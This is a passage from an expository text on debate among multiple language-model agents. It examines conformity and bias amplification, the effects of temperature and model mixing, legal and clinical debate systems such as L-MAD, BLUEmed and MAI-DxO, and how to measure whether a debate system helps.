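The experiments so far count errors, which requires knowing the right answer. But an investment portfolio proves good or bad only years later, and reasonable people may never agree on who was to blame for a quarrel. Researchers can't count harmful and corrective flips in such cases, but a group's bias can still do damage, for instance by favouring one country's companies or disadvantaging women who apply for loans. It is therefore useful to compare the agents' initial bias with the group's final bias.

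### Investors and graders

Okawa made this comparison in the portfolio and grading experiments from the opening section. In the portfolio experiment, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano each proposed a diversified portfolio worth $10,000 and debated the proposals for seven rounds. Bias was the share of the money in US companies, and performance was the return above that of a world stock fund. In the grading experiment, six graders, either all GPT-3.5 or all GPT-4, compared 148 pairs of replies. Each pair had one reply from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. Bias was the graders' tendency to prefer their own model's replies, and performance was agreement with human graders.

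The experiments varied the sampling temperature. Near zero, a model almost always picks the most likely word, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely words more often. At a temperature of 0.1, the groups settled on a biased consensus within one or two rounds. At 0.8 and 1.4, the bias in their first answers influenced them less. Groups run at temperatures below about 0.5 also performed worse. The investors converged on US companies, and the GPT-3.5 graders converged on replies written by GPT-3.5.

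US companies account for well over half the value of the world's stock markets, so even a neutral portfolio would hold mostly US shares. The returns cover only five weeks, from December 2025 to January 2026, and Okawa acknowledges that short-term market movements could affect them. GPT-4 graders may prefer GPT-4's replies because those replies are better, so the GPT-3.5 graders are stronger evidence of bias.

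Low temperature also produces agreement without discussion, because identical agents that always give their most likely answer all give the same one. Bias grew from round to round, which suggests that discussion added to it, but the experiments didn't test whether bias also grows when agents revise their answers alone.

### How a lean grows from round to round

Okawa explains the results with a model that physicists developed for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. Suppose every agent chooses between two options, scored +1 and −1. The group's position $m$ is the average score, so 0 is an even split, 1 is unanimity for the first option, and 0.6 means that eight agents in ten chose it. In its simplest form, the model predicts the next round's position from the present one:

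$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{J\,m_t + h}{\tau}\right)$$

The conformity $J$ is how strongly agents respond to the group's current position. The individual bias $h$ is each agent's lean before it reads the others' answers. The noise $\tau$ represents the sampling temperature and divides both, so a noisier agent responds less to its peers and to its own bias. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, leaves small numbers almost unchanged and keeps large ones between −1 and 1, the values that represent a unanimous group.

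The table starts from an even split, with conformity 1 and bias 0.05.

| Round | Position at noise 0.5 | Position at noise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

At noise 0.5, an agent on its own chooses the favoured option 55% of the time, and a tester would need several hundred answers to detect this bias. By the fifth round, 97% of the agents choose that option. At noise 2, the share settles at about 52%.

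In each round, dividing by 0.5 doubles a small position and adds another 0.1, so the lean keeps growing until the group is nearly unanimous. Dividing by 2 instead halves the position and adds 0.025, so each earlier contribution fades and the total levels off near 0.05. The change between these two outcomes occurs where conformity equals noise.

A vote without discussion also amplifies a shared bias, but less than debate does. If eleven independent agents each choose the favoured option with probability 55%, it wins the vote 63% of the time. But the count will often be six to five or seven to four, so the user can see that the question is open. After the debate in the table, the same agents would be unanimous or close to it.

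### Conformity without arguments

To test the model, Okawa reduced debate to an exchange of choices without reasons. Agents chose between two meaningless symbols, or decided whether Jane or John should take on a workplace task, and after each round they saw a list of the other agents' choices. Neither task has a right answer, and the experimenter could add a known bias by directly raising the probability of one option. With GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 405B and DeepSeek-V3, weak biases led groups to near-unanimity at low temperatures.

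The experiments on harmful flips could not fully separate the effect of the number of opponents from the effect of their arguments. In this experiment, the agents had no arguments to read, so any influence came from their peers' choices alone. But it is a weak test of how agents behave when something is at stake, because an agent loses nothing by copying its peers when choosing between two meaningless symbols.

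Experimenters can also use the model to obtain separate estimates of conformity and individual bias from the record of a debate. On the Jane-or-John task, Llama models had little gender bias but clear conformity, and DeepSeek had the strongest conformity. The conformity estimates for GPT models were negative, meaning that these agents tended to move away from their peers' choices. If those estimates are right, GPT agents were nearly unanimous at low temperature because the low temperature sharpened their individual bias, which a single agent would also have shown. Agreement within a group therefore does not establish that its members influenced one another.

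### Why small groups change gradually

In an extremely large group with no individual bias, an even split is stable when conformity is slightly weaker than noise, but the smallest imbalance grows when conformity is slightly stronger. Physicists call this abrupt change at the turning point a phase transition.

Debates usually have three to ten agents, and in groups that small, chance makes the threshold less sharp. Eleven agents that each toss a coin end up 0.25 away from an even split on average, compared with 0.025 for a thousand agents. A small group can therefore look aligned by chance alone. It can also start with a majority against its members' shared bias. In the example with noise 0.5, a group that starts below about −0.10 moves towards the option its members like less. Eleven independent agents with a 55% lean start that low 17% of the time, and a thousand agents practically never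 do. Averaged over many debates, biased consensus in small groups declines gradually as temperature rises, as Okawa observed.

In a debate of five or ten agents, there is no temperature at which the problem suddenly disappears. The same question may also produce a confident consensus for one answer in one run and for the opposite answer in the next, so a single run reveals little about the group's bias.

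### What weakened biased consensus

In the version of the model that Okawa adapted to debate, conformity is an agent's response to one peer multiplied by the number of peers it reads, so removing links between agents should reduce the pull toward a shared bias. Suppose each peer an agent reads adds 0.1 to conformity, bias is 0.05 and noise is 0.8. If each agent reads ten peers, the group settles at 0.77, with 89% of agents on the favoured option. If each reads five, the group settles at 0.16, with 58% on that option.

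In the experiments with symbols, groups with fewer links ended closer to an even split, as predicted. More randomness also helped, whether from a higher temperature or from sampling a wider range of likely words. The paper contradicts itself on whether showing agents one another's confidence raises or lowers conformity, so that experiment is weak evidence either way.

In the full model, more randomness also weakens an agent's preference for the correct answer, where there is one, because that preference is divided by the noise. This effect can't be seen in the tasks with symbols. A hospital that raised the temperature to stop its agents from copying one another would also make each agent less likely to follow the evidence in the file.

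Mixing models was another partial remedy. Okawa compared uniform groups of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek agents with groups that combined models, at a temperature of 1.2 and with varying amounts of added bias. The final positions of uniform groups ranged from −0.7 to 0.5, and those of mixed groups from −0.5 to 0.2. The majority fell from 85% to 75% of the agents at the negative extreme, and from 75% to 60% at the positive extreme. The model closely predicted the mixed groups' results using only measurements from uniform groups, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve to existing results.

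Mixing temperatures had much less effect on the realistic tasks. For portfolios, replacing a common temperature of 1.5 with a mixture of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 lowered the bias score from 0.918 to 0.898 (standard error about 0.01 for each). For grading, the score fell from 0.895 (standard error nearly 0.04) to 0.876. Performance rose slightly on both tasks. All four changes are small enough to be due to chance, and bias remained high. The paper lists six investors in the mixed groups and ten in the original experiment. If the comparison groups also had ten agents, the smaller group size may have contributed to the drop in bias, since group size is a cause of conformity in the model.

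The model leaves out much of a real debate. Every answer is one of a few options, agents remember only the previous round, and no agent has an expert role. Okawa tested it on four tasks, none of them medical or legal. It is better suited to explaining how agreement can arise from very little than to predicting how biased a particular panel will be.

### Different leans and different abilities

Mixing models weakened biased consensus in Okawa's experiments, but Wynn and colleagues found that groups of strong and weak models often lost accuracy when they debated. The first result concerns differences in bias (the direction in which models lean), and the second concerns differences in competence (how often they are right).

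Diverse biases help because opposite biases cancel. In the model with conformity 1 and noise 0.5, suppose half the agents have a bias of 0.5 towards one option and half have the same bias towards the other. An imbalance in the group then shrinks by about 16% per round, so the even split is stable. Each half mostly keeps its own view, and the user sees the disagreement. If the opposing biases are only 0.05, they still cancel, but conformity nearly doubles an accidental imbalance each round, and the group ends up agreeing on an option determined by chance.

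Differences in competence offer no such benefit. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, with independent errors. Their majority is right 79% of the time, so a user would do better to consult the strong model alone. A vote can correct only mistakes that most members do not share, so the best group has members of similarly high ability that make different mistakes.

Ferreira and colleagues found a very clear effect of competence. Groups of three strong models scored 93.7%, groups of three middling ones 87.0% and groups of three weak ones 75.6%, and every mixed group ranked where its members' strength predicts. Diversity did reduce debate's disadvantage against a vote. Groups made from two models, with the stronger one duplicated, scored 2.7 points lower in debate than in a vote of equal size, while groups of four different models matched a vote of fifteen samples.

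Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee different mistakes. In *The Cost of Consensus*, a mixed group of Qwen and Llama agents scored 33.7% on the difficult arithmetic problems, below uniform groups of either model (58.8% and 39.3%). Averaging a strong and a weak model can't explain a score below both. Mixed groups whose members revised their answers alone showed a similar loss, so communication was probably not the main cause. Bertalanič and Fortuna also found about as much conformity in mixed groups as in uniform ones. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a broad benchmark of debate methods, mixed groups of three small models only occasionally beat the best uniform group.

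Grading provides a more direct test of diversity of bias. Models that compare two replies often favour one because of its place in the prompt. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this by swapping the order of the replies and counting how often the verdict stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini was consistent in 79.3% of 480 comparisons when it judged alone. With a copy of itself as critic, its consistency was 66.7% after one round and 64.8% after three. When the critic was instead an older Qwen model, modified so that order could not affect it, the figures were 81.7% and 83.1%.

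The modified critic prevented the fall, although the gain over GPT-4o-mini alone may be chance. It helped because it lacked the bias, since it was an older model and there is no reason to think it a better grader. However, a verdict that changes at random also counts as inconsistent under this measure, and the instructions encouraged critics to disagree with the judge, so some of the apparent bias in the ordinary debates may be instability. Instability is also bad in a grader, but it needs a different remedy from stronger bias.

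Ma and colleagues also had one model read several independent verdicts and then give its own. This model's consistency was usually within about two points of a single judge's, so keeping the first judgments separate avoided most of the harm.

### When a mixed group is more biased than its members

The bias of each model in a group does not predict the bias of the group. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, formed groups of three different models from a pool of ten that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The groups used personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, or whether a bank customer was a high credit risk. They debated until they agreed, for up to five rounds. The table shows one measure of bias, the difference in accuracy between men and women, for three groups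 on the income task. The two debate columns are for two ways of arranging the exchange.

| Group | Members alone | Debate, first format | Debate, second format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

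The first group was more biased than any of its members, and the second was less biased than any of its members. Across all the groups, this gap fell by a median of 3% on the income task and 8% on the credit task. In the worst 5% of comparisons, though, it grew by at least 38% on the income task and 45% on the credit task. The typical result supports mixing models, but a bank has to choose a particular group, and it could choose one with a much larger gap.

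The evidence for extreme increases in bias is weaker than the evidence that group bias is hard to predict. The income test covered only 488 people, so a gap of this kind between men and women has a standard error of roughly three percentage points. Madigan and colleagues report that debate multiplied some biases by as much as ten, but such a ratio can look dramatic when the starting value is close to zero. For example, Grok 4 alone scored 0.023 on another measure, the gap in precision. If a group containing Grok scored 0.23, that would count as a tenfold increase, although several of the other models scored about that much by themselves.

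### Who answers first

When the agents in a debate lean in different directions, the group's position may depend on which agent gives way. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) studied this by having three models assign blame in everyday disputes. The disputes came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and the researchers chose the 1,000 posts on which commenters disagreed most. The models could blame the writer, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. Each debate stopped when the models agreed, or after four rounds.

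In the parallel version, two models answered at the same time and then read each other's reasons. The figures are percentages of all disputes.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Never agreed | Changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1 | 9.4 | Claude 28.2, GPT 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0 | 11.5 | Claude 34.1, Gemini 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6 | 17.4 | GPT 0.6, Gemini 41.2 |

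Claude and GPT initially disagreed on 339 disputes. Claude changed its verdict in 282 of them and GPT in 31. GPT also had the stronger bias, clearing the writer and blaming the other party in 79% of its first verdicts, compared with 56% for Claude. The verdicts after debate largely resembled GPT's. A bias can therefore become the group's position without a majority holding it, if the agent that holds it rarely changes its verdict. There was no correct verdict to compare against, so the fact that GPT changed its verdict less often is not evidence that it judged better.

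GPT readily adopted Claude's verdict when it answered second. The two models agreed on 66% of disputes when neither saw the other's answer. When Claude answered first, they agreed in the first round on nearly 90%. When GPT answered first, they agreed on only 40%, so Claude seems to have moved away from the verdict it read.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that one earlier verdict in the same round multiplies the odds of the next model repeating it by 9.2 if that model is GPT, 5.2 if it is Gemini and 1.03 if it is Claude. If GPT would otherwise have chosen a verdict with a probability of 20%, a single peer choosing it first raises that probability to 70%. For Claude it stays at about 20%. Conformity therefore depends partly on the procedure, and a test of GPT in parallel debates would have been a misleading guide to its behavior in sequential ones.

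Speaking order also mattered in debates among three models. GPT steered more than 70% of disputes towards clearing the writer when it went first and Claude went last, but not when Claude went second. Almost every sequential three-way debate ended in agreement, so a user who saw only the final verdict would have had no sign that a different order might have changed it.

Changing the instructions affected how often the models revised their positions more than it affected which models revised most. When they were told that agreement mattered as much as correctness, all three models revised more often, but GPT remained the least flexible. When they were told to prioritize convincing the opponent, more debates ended without agreement.

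Each debate ran only once, and newer models have replaced all three, so the exact rates will not carry over to current systems. Gemini cleared the writer in about 27% of disputes when it judged alone, but in about 51% of its first verdicts in a parallel debate, before it had read anything from the other model. The debate instructions alone nearly doubled the rate, so testing models separately before combining them can give a misleading measure of their bias. A bias test has to use the same prompts and speaking order as the finished system.

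## Legal and clinical tasks on which debate has helped

Some of the best results for debate come from law and medicine. Of three recent systems, one judges statements about the Japanese Civil Code, one looks for errors in clinical notes and one diagnoses difficult hospital cases. Their designers report that each outperforms a single model. But each system also gives its agents something the single model lacked, such as expert roles, reference texts or more attempts, so the gains may not come from discussion.

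### Applying a statute

*L-MAD* uses 264 questions from three years of COLIEE, a competition in legal text processing. Each question asks whether a statement follows from one or more articles of the Civil Code. For example, one article makes the contracts of an adult under guardianship voidable, except for everyday purchases, so the statement that the guardian may cancel a purchase of daily necessities is false.

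Three copies of one model, each with an automatically generated expert role, discussed every question. In the consensus version, they continued until all three agreed or they reached the turn limit, at which point agreement between two was enough. In the voting version, they discussed for three rounds and then ranked the answers. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the three years.

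| Model | One agent | One agent with six solved examples | Vote of three | Debate to consensus | Debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 | 80.4 | 83.0 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 83.5 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 86.4 | 90.0 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.9 | 63.4 | 73.1 | 64.5 | 68.5 |

The reported gain of up to 8% compares debate with the weaker single-agent methods. Compared with the best single-agent method, debate scored 6.4 points higher with Qwen3-8B (about 17 questions) and 4.9 points higher with Qwen3-30B-A3B (about 13 questions). With the other two models, debate did worse than a vote.

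The vote was a weak baseline. It used three answers, whereas a three-round debate among three agents can take as much compute as 15 answers (see the earlier section on equal compute). The experimenters also set a low temperature of 0.1, so the vote was little more than one answer counted three times. The debating agents ran at the same temperature, but their roles gave them some variety. A vote among the same three roles without discussion would show what the discussion added, but *L-MAD* has no such control.

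In the paper's two worked examples of success, no debater needed to correct another, which suggests that the roles or the instructions mattered. The first example involves a legal article under which nobody can cancel a representative's act because the representative lacks full legal capacity, unless the person represented also lacks it. A single model missed the exception in all three runs. In the debate, the first debater to speak noticed it and the other two agreed. The second example, about costs shared between co-owners, follows the same pattern.

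In one example of failure, all three agents correctly accepted that someone who holds land as security must pay its running costs unless the contract provides otherwise. In the next round, one agent objected that the article does not contain the words about the contract, and all three switched to the wrong answer. In tests with Qwen3-8B, accuracy tended to fall as the number of rounds rose from one to five, and to rise slightly as the group grew from two agents to five.

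Disagreement between models was a useful warning of error. Among what *L-MAD* calls mid-tier models, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time. Split votes, about a quarter of the total, were right 48% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss. *L-MAD* proposes sending split votes to a lawyer and automating the unanimous ones, but about three in ten of the automated answers would then be wrong.

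### Consensus or a vote

In the table above, consensus did better with the two larger models and voting with the two smaller ones. *L-MAD* argues that the pressure to agree leads capable models to find errors but weaker ones to simply conform. However, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B were about equally accurate alone, so ability at this task cannot explain why they did best under different rules. The two rules also differ by only two to four points.

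Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, related the choice between voting and consensus to the type of task. They compared three consensus rules and four voting rules on six benchmarks. With Llama 3 8B, consensus scored an average of 2.8 points higher on knowledge questions, and voting scored an average of 13.2 points higher on reasoning tasks. They attribute this to agreement requirements filtering out individual factual errors, while voting keeps several lines of reasoning open. The table shows the averages for each family of rules and adds the results for the larger Llama 3 70B.

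| Benchmark | 8B: voting | 8B: consensus | 70B: one agent | 70B: voting | 70B: consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: MMLU | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| Knowledge: MMLU-Pro | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| Knowledge: GPQA | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| Reasoning: reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| Reasoning: several steps (StrategyQA) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
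| Reasoning: murder mysteries (MuSR) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

The voting averages exclude a rule that let agents approve as many answers as they liked. Under that rule, 59% of debates on MMLU ended without a decision because agents approved too many answers.

Two thirds of voting's 13.2-point advantage on reasoning tasks comes from the murder mysteries, where the small model often failed to follow the consensus instructions. The 70B model followed them, and the gap on the murder mysteries disappeared. With that model, consensus's average advantage on knowledge questions shrinks to 0.7 points and voting's on reasoning tasks to 4.4, nearly all of it from reading comprehension. Some questions in the reading comprehension benchmark have no answer in the text. Consensus did worse on the answerable questions and better on the unanswerable ones, which could help in a hospital or law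 firm when the file does not contain the answer. Debate of either form beat a single 70B agent that reasoned step by step in only three of the 12 comparisons.

Debates averaged 1.42 rounds under consensus and 3.38 under voting, so the extra discussion may explain some of the difference in results.

Later work does not support choosing a decision rule by type of task. Consensus did better with two of the four models at applying a statute to a case, even though that is a reasoning task. When Carro and colleagues required panels of model judges to agree, accuracy fell on a task that mostly tested factual knowledge. Kaesberg and colleagues report a more useful result, that accuracy on StrategyQA rose when agents worked more independently. It rose by 3.3 points when every agent drafted an answer before reading the others, and by 7.4 points when agents could afterwards see only one another's solutions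 from the previous round.

### Finding wrong terms in clinical notes

A clinical note can contain a plausible but wrong term, such as "atrial flutter" in place of "atrial fibrillation". *BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate system in which two expert agents look for such errors using different evidence. One receives passages from the Mayo Clinic's website and the other from WebMD, a consumer health site. Each agent names any wrong term, proposes a replacement and cites its passages. If they disagree about the verdict or the terms, each replies once to the other.

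A judge then reads the arguments and further passages from both sites, but not the note, so that it decides based on the cited evidence rather than its own impression of the patient. Finally, fixed rules can cancel an alert, for example when neither expert has named both a wrong term and a replacement.

The test set has 597 notes, and medical experts inserted an error into 311 of them. The table shows results for GPT-4o with a few solved examples in the prompt. The counts follow from the published percentages.

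| Method | Accuracy (%) | Errors found (of 311) | False alarms (of 286) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with Mayo Clinic passages | 57.3 | 87 | 31 |
| One agent with WebMD passages | 59.0 | 93 | 27 |
| Debate without passages | 55.9 | 249 | 201 |
| Full system | 69.1 | 199 | 72 |

Debate without reference passages scored little better than the 52.1% a program would get by flagging every note. The full system beat the better single agent by ten points. You et al. conclude that retrieval (looking up reference passages) and debate complement each other.

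The fixed rules may account for part of the ten-point gain. They mostly cancel alerts, and the main fault of debate without passages was too many alerts. Several of the rules also target false alarms that the team saw during development. The team did not test the system without its rules, with one shared source, or with a judge who could read the note. It also did not test a single agent with both sources and the same rules. The gain can therefore be attributed only to the system as a whole. Because the judge cannot see the note, it also has little chance of noticing an error that both experts missed.

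Changing the model had a large effect on the system's scores. With solved examples in the prompt, the system scored 61.5% with GPT-5.2, below its score with the older GPT-4o. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it scored 69.2% without examples and 53.9% with them. With small open models, it often scored close to chance. A hospital that updates the model would have to retest the whole system.

You et al. consider the system too inaccurate to work alone and suggest using it to flag notes for a clinician. Each note takes four to six model calls and costs about four cents, but the clinician's time costs more. More than half of the test notes contain an error, but the share in real notes is presumably far lower. If it were 2%, a thousand notes would include 20 errors. At the rates in the table, the system would find about 13 of them and raise about 246 false alarms, so only one alert in twenty would be correct.

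### Diagnosing a case one test at a time

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a short description of the patient and chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order. Another model holds the full file and releases only what the system requests. If the file lacks a result, that model invents a plausible one, because answering "not available" would reveal that the test was not part of the original case. Each visit costs a nominal $300, and each test has a price from a US health system. A judging model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

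One language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first ranks the three most likely diagnoses, the second chooses tests, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. They then agree on whether to ask a question, order tests or give a diagnosis. This is debate only in a loose sense, since the doctors divide the work instead of each answering independently first.

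| Method | Correct diagnoses (%) | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians, on 56 of the cases | 19.9 | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5 | $7,184 |

With o3, the panel without a budget scored 3.3 points higher than the model alone, a difference of ten cases that was not statistically significant. Combining several panels produced a significant gain of 6.9 points, but this method made several attempts at each case, while o3 alone made one. Across models from several developers, the average gain was 11 points, and weaker models tended to gain the most.

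The saving on tests is more convincing. The panel cut costs by 40% without a budget and by 69% with one, and accuracy did not fall in either case. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

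The savings may not require a panel. When working alone, o3 was prompted to order tests, ask questions and reach a diagnosis, but the prompt did not mention cost. The experiment lacked a control in which a single agent was instructed to weigh prices and look for contrary evidence. This control would be cheap to run, since computation costs about 15 cents per case. At that price, a hospital would also have little reason to reject the panel for using more tokens if it did save thousands of dollars in tests.

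### Physicians, and the first hospital test

The comparison with physicians is very weak evidence about debate, because o3 alone already scored almost 59 points higher than they did. The physicians also worked under unusual conditions. All were generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience, and the cases were ones they might normally refer to a specialist. They could not use search engines or other online medical sources, partly because the answers were online.

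Microsoft published a peer-reviewed version of its MAI-DxO study in *Science* on 22 October 2026. In this version, physicians could use reference materials and diagnosed 36.1% of the cases correctly, compared with 83.2% for MAI-DxO, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. Without reference materials, physicians scored about 22%, Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas* reports. On a new set of 325 emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and physicians 46.8%.

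Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that performance depends heavily on the underlying model and that the system's gains are limited in emergency cases. In a separate study of emergency diagnosis, a single OpenAI model was correct or nearly correct in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The two studies used different methods, so comparing the 67% with the 80.3% does not show how much a panel helps.

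All of this evidence comes from existing case records. Begeek reports that in late October 2026 Microsoft was planning a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare the system's recommendations with physicians'. Інше ТВ's *Не тільки страшилки. ШІ від Microsoft ставить діагноз точніше за лікарів* (2026) reports that hospital testing should start within two months. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, expects major deployments in 2027, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026).

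None of the 304 journal cases involves a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease the patient does not have. In ordinary practice, such a mistake can lead to unnecessary biopsies and treatment.

### What the gains have in common

In all three systems, agents can check claims against an article of the Civil Code, a reference passage or a test result, rather than relying only on a peer's opinion. The two medical systems also bring in new evidence. In BLUEmed, each expert must cite passages that the other has not seen, which may help agents avoid the failure to share private facts seen in the earlier hidden-profile experiment.

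Debate also helps only if the models are capable enough. Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy when it debated questions on the Civil Code, and the smallest models failed at the clinical notes. But the strongest models gained little. Qwen3-32B did no better in debate than in a vote of three, and the diagnostic panel did not significantly improve o3's accuracy. Debate may be most useful to models that can recognise a good argument but still miss things on their own. A hospital that measures a gain from debate could therefore lose that gain when it switches to a stronger model.

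Reference passages, expert roles, rules against false alarms and instructions about cost do not require agents to talk to one another. A hospital or law firm could give all of them to a single agent first, then to several agents that vote independently, and add discussion only if it improves the results further.

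## What to measure before trusting a debate system

Improvements from debate reported in published studies may not carry over to another hospital, model or kind of case, so anyone relying on a debate system must first test it on the kinds of decisions they will use it for. In a hypothetical example, an emergency department wants three agents to advise whether each patient needs a hospital bed. Each agent answers once and revises its answer twice, and the final majority answer becomes the recommendation. The department tests the system on 1,000 past patients, of whom 100 needed admission. Unnecessary admissions waste beds, but missing a patient who needs admission is more serious because the patient could die.

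### Three comparisons

The simplest baseline for a debate system is its best agent working alone. The department has to choose that agent on different patients from those used in the comparison, because the top score is partly luck. If three agents are each right about 84% of the time, the highest of their scores on 1,000 patients will be about one percentage point too high on average.

The next baseline is a vote on the agents' first answers, which needs no extra model calls. The last is the equal-compute baseline, which for a debate of this size is a vote of about fifteen samples, based on the token count in the earlier section. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds that testers should declare, before seeing any results, which resources they will match. Otherwise they can choose tokens, money or time afterwards, depending on which makes the debate look best.

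Suppose the best member is right on 84.0% of patients, the first vote on 85.0%, the vote of fifteen on 86.5% and the debate on 88.0%. The debate is more accurate than the other three, and many evaluations would end here.

Every method should be tested on the same patients, because some patients are harder than others and using different sets would add noise to the comparison. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a paired bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the difference in accuracy between two methods. A program draws 1,000 patients at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats and keeping each patient's results from both methods together, then recalculates the difference. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the differences gives the 95% confidence interval.

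### Counting what the discussion changed

The gain of three points over the first vote is a balance between two larger numbers. Let $r$ be the share of patients for whom the first vote was wrong and the debate right, and $s$ the share for whom the reverse happened. In the example, debate repaired 60 answers and spoiled 30:

$$r - s = \frac{60}{1000} - \frac{30}{1000} = 0.03.$$

These are changes in the group's answer, so the flips of single agents need their own count. The three agents gave 3,000 first answers, 2,470 of them correct. By the end, 100 of the correct answers had become wrong and 240 of the 530 wrong ones had become correct. The corrective rate $a$ and the harmful rate $b$ over the whole debate are therefore

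$$a = \frac{240}{530} = 45.3\%, \qquad b = \frac{100}{2470} = 4.0\%.$$

An agent that changes its answer and then changes it back does not show up in these rates, so the department should also keep the counts for each round.

The next count concerns correct minorities. Before discussion, one agent was right and two were wrong about 110 patients. A vote gets all of these wrong, so they are the cases where discussion has most to offer. Debate repaired 60 of them. In 45 others the correct agent gave in, and in the last five it held out and lost. The rate of lost correct minorities is

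$$L = \frac{\text{correct minorities with no correct agent left at the end}}{\text{all correct minorities}} = \frac{45}{110} = 41\%.$$

Some of the 45 may have been lucky guesses, since there are only two possible answers. Clinicians can read each correct agent's first response and record whether its reasons were sound.

### Counting errors by what they cost

The remaining measures describe the state of the group, so the department can calculate each one before and after the discussion.

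| Measure | How to calculate it | First vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right answers ÷ patients | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| Unnecessary admissions | count | 138 | 96 |
| Missed admissions (severe errors) | count | 12 | 24 |
| Wrong consensus | unanimous wrong answers ÷ patients | 4.0% | 11.0% |
| Unreliability of agreement | unanimous wrong answers ÷ unanimous answers | 5.7% (40 of 700) | 11.6% (110 of 950) |
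| Calibration error | formula below | 0.050 | 0.117 |
| Missed admissions, patients over 75 | missed ÷ those who needed a bed | 5 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Missed admissions, other patients | missed ÷ those who needed a bed | 7 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| Weighted harm | 20 × missed + unnecessary admissions | 378 | 576 |

Average accuracy rose because 900 of the 1,000 patients did not need admission, and debate correctly sent more of them home. But it also sent home more patients who should have been admitted. It corrected three missed admissions and created 15 new ones. If debate were as likely to correct a missed admission as to create one, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, so 42 fewer unnecessary admissions and 12 more missed ones appear as a net gain of 30 correct decisions.

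Whether the debate does more harm than the vote depends on $w$, the number of wasted beds that are as bad as one missed patient. The vote causes $12w + 138$ units of harm and the debate $24w + 96$, so the debate is worse whenever $w$ is above 3.5. Clinicians may disagree about whether $w$ should be 20 or 200, but few would put it below four. They should choose $w$ before the test and grade each error without knowing which method made it.

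Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Group the answers by confidence, let $n_b$ be the number of answers in group $b$, and compare the group's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\right|$$

In the table, confidence is the share of agents behind the answer. Before discussion, the 700 unanimous answers had a confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 94.3%, and the 300 split answers had a confidence of 66.7% and an accuracy of 63.3%. The calibration error is 0.7 × 0.057 + 0.3 × 0.033 = 0.050. The same calculation works with the confidence that agents write in their answers. In the exam-question experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the calibration error was 0.271 for debate and 0.079 for five independent samples. A low calibration error is not enough on its own, because a system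 that assigns 88% confidence to every patient and is right on 88% has no calibration error, but its confidence can't be used to choose which patients to check.

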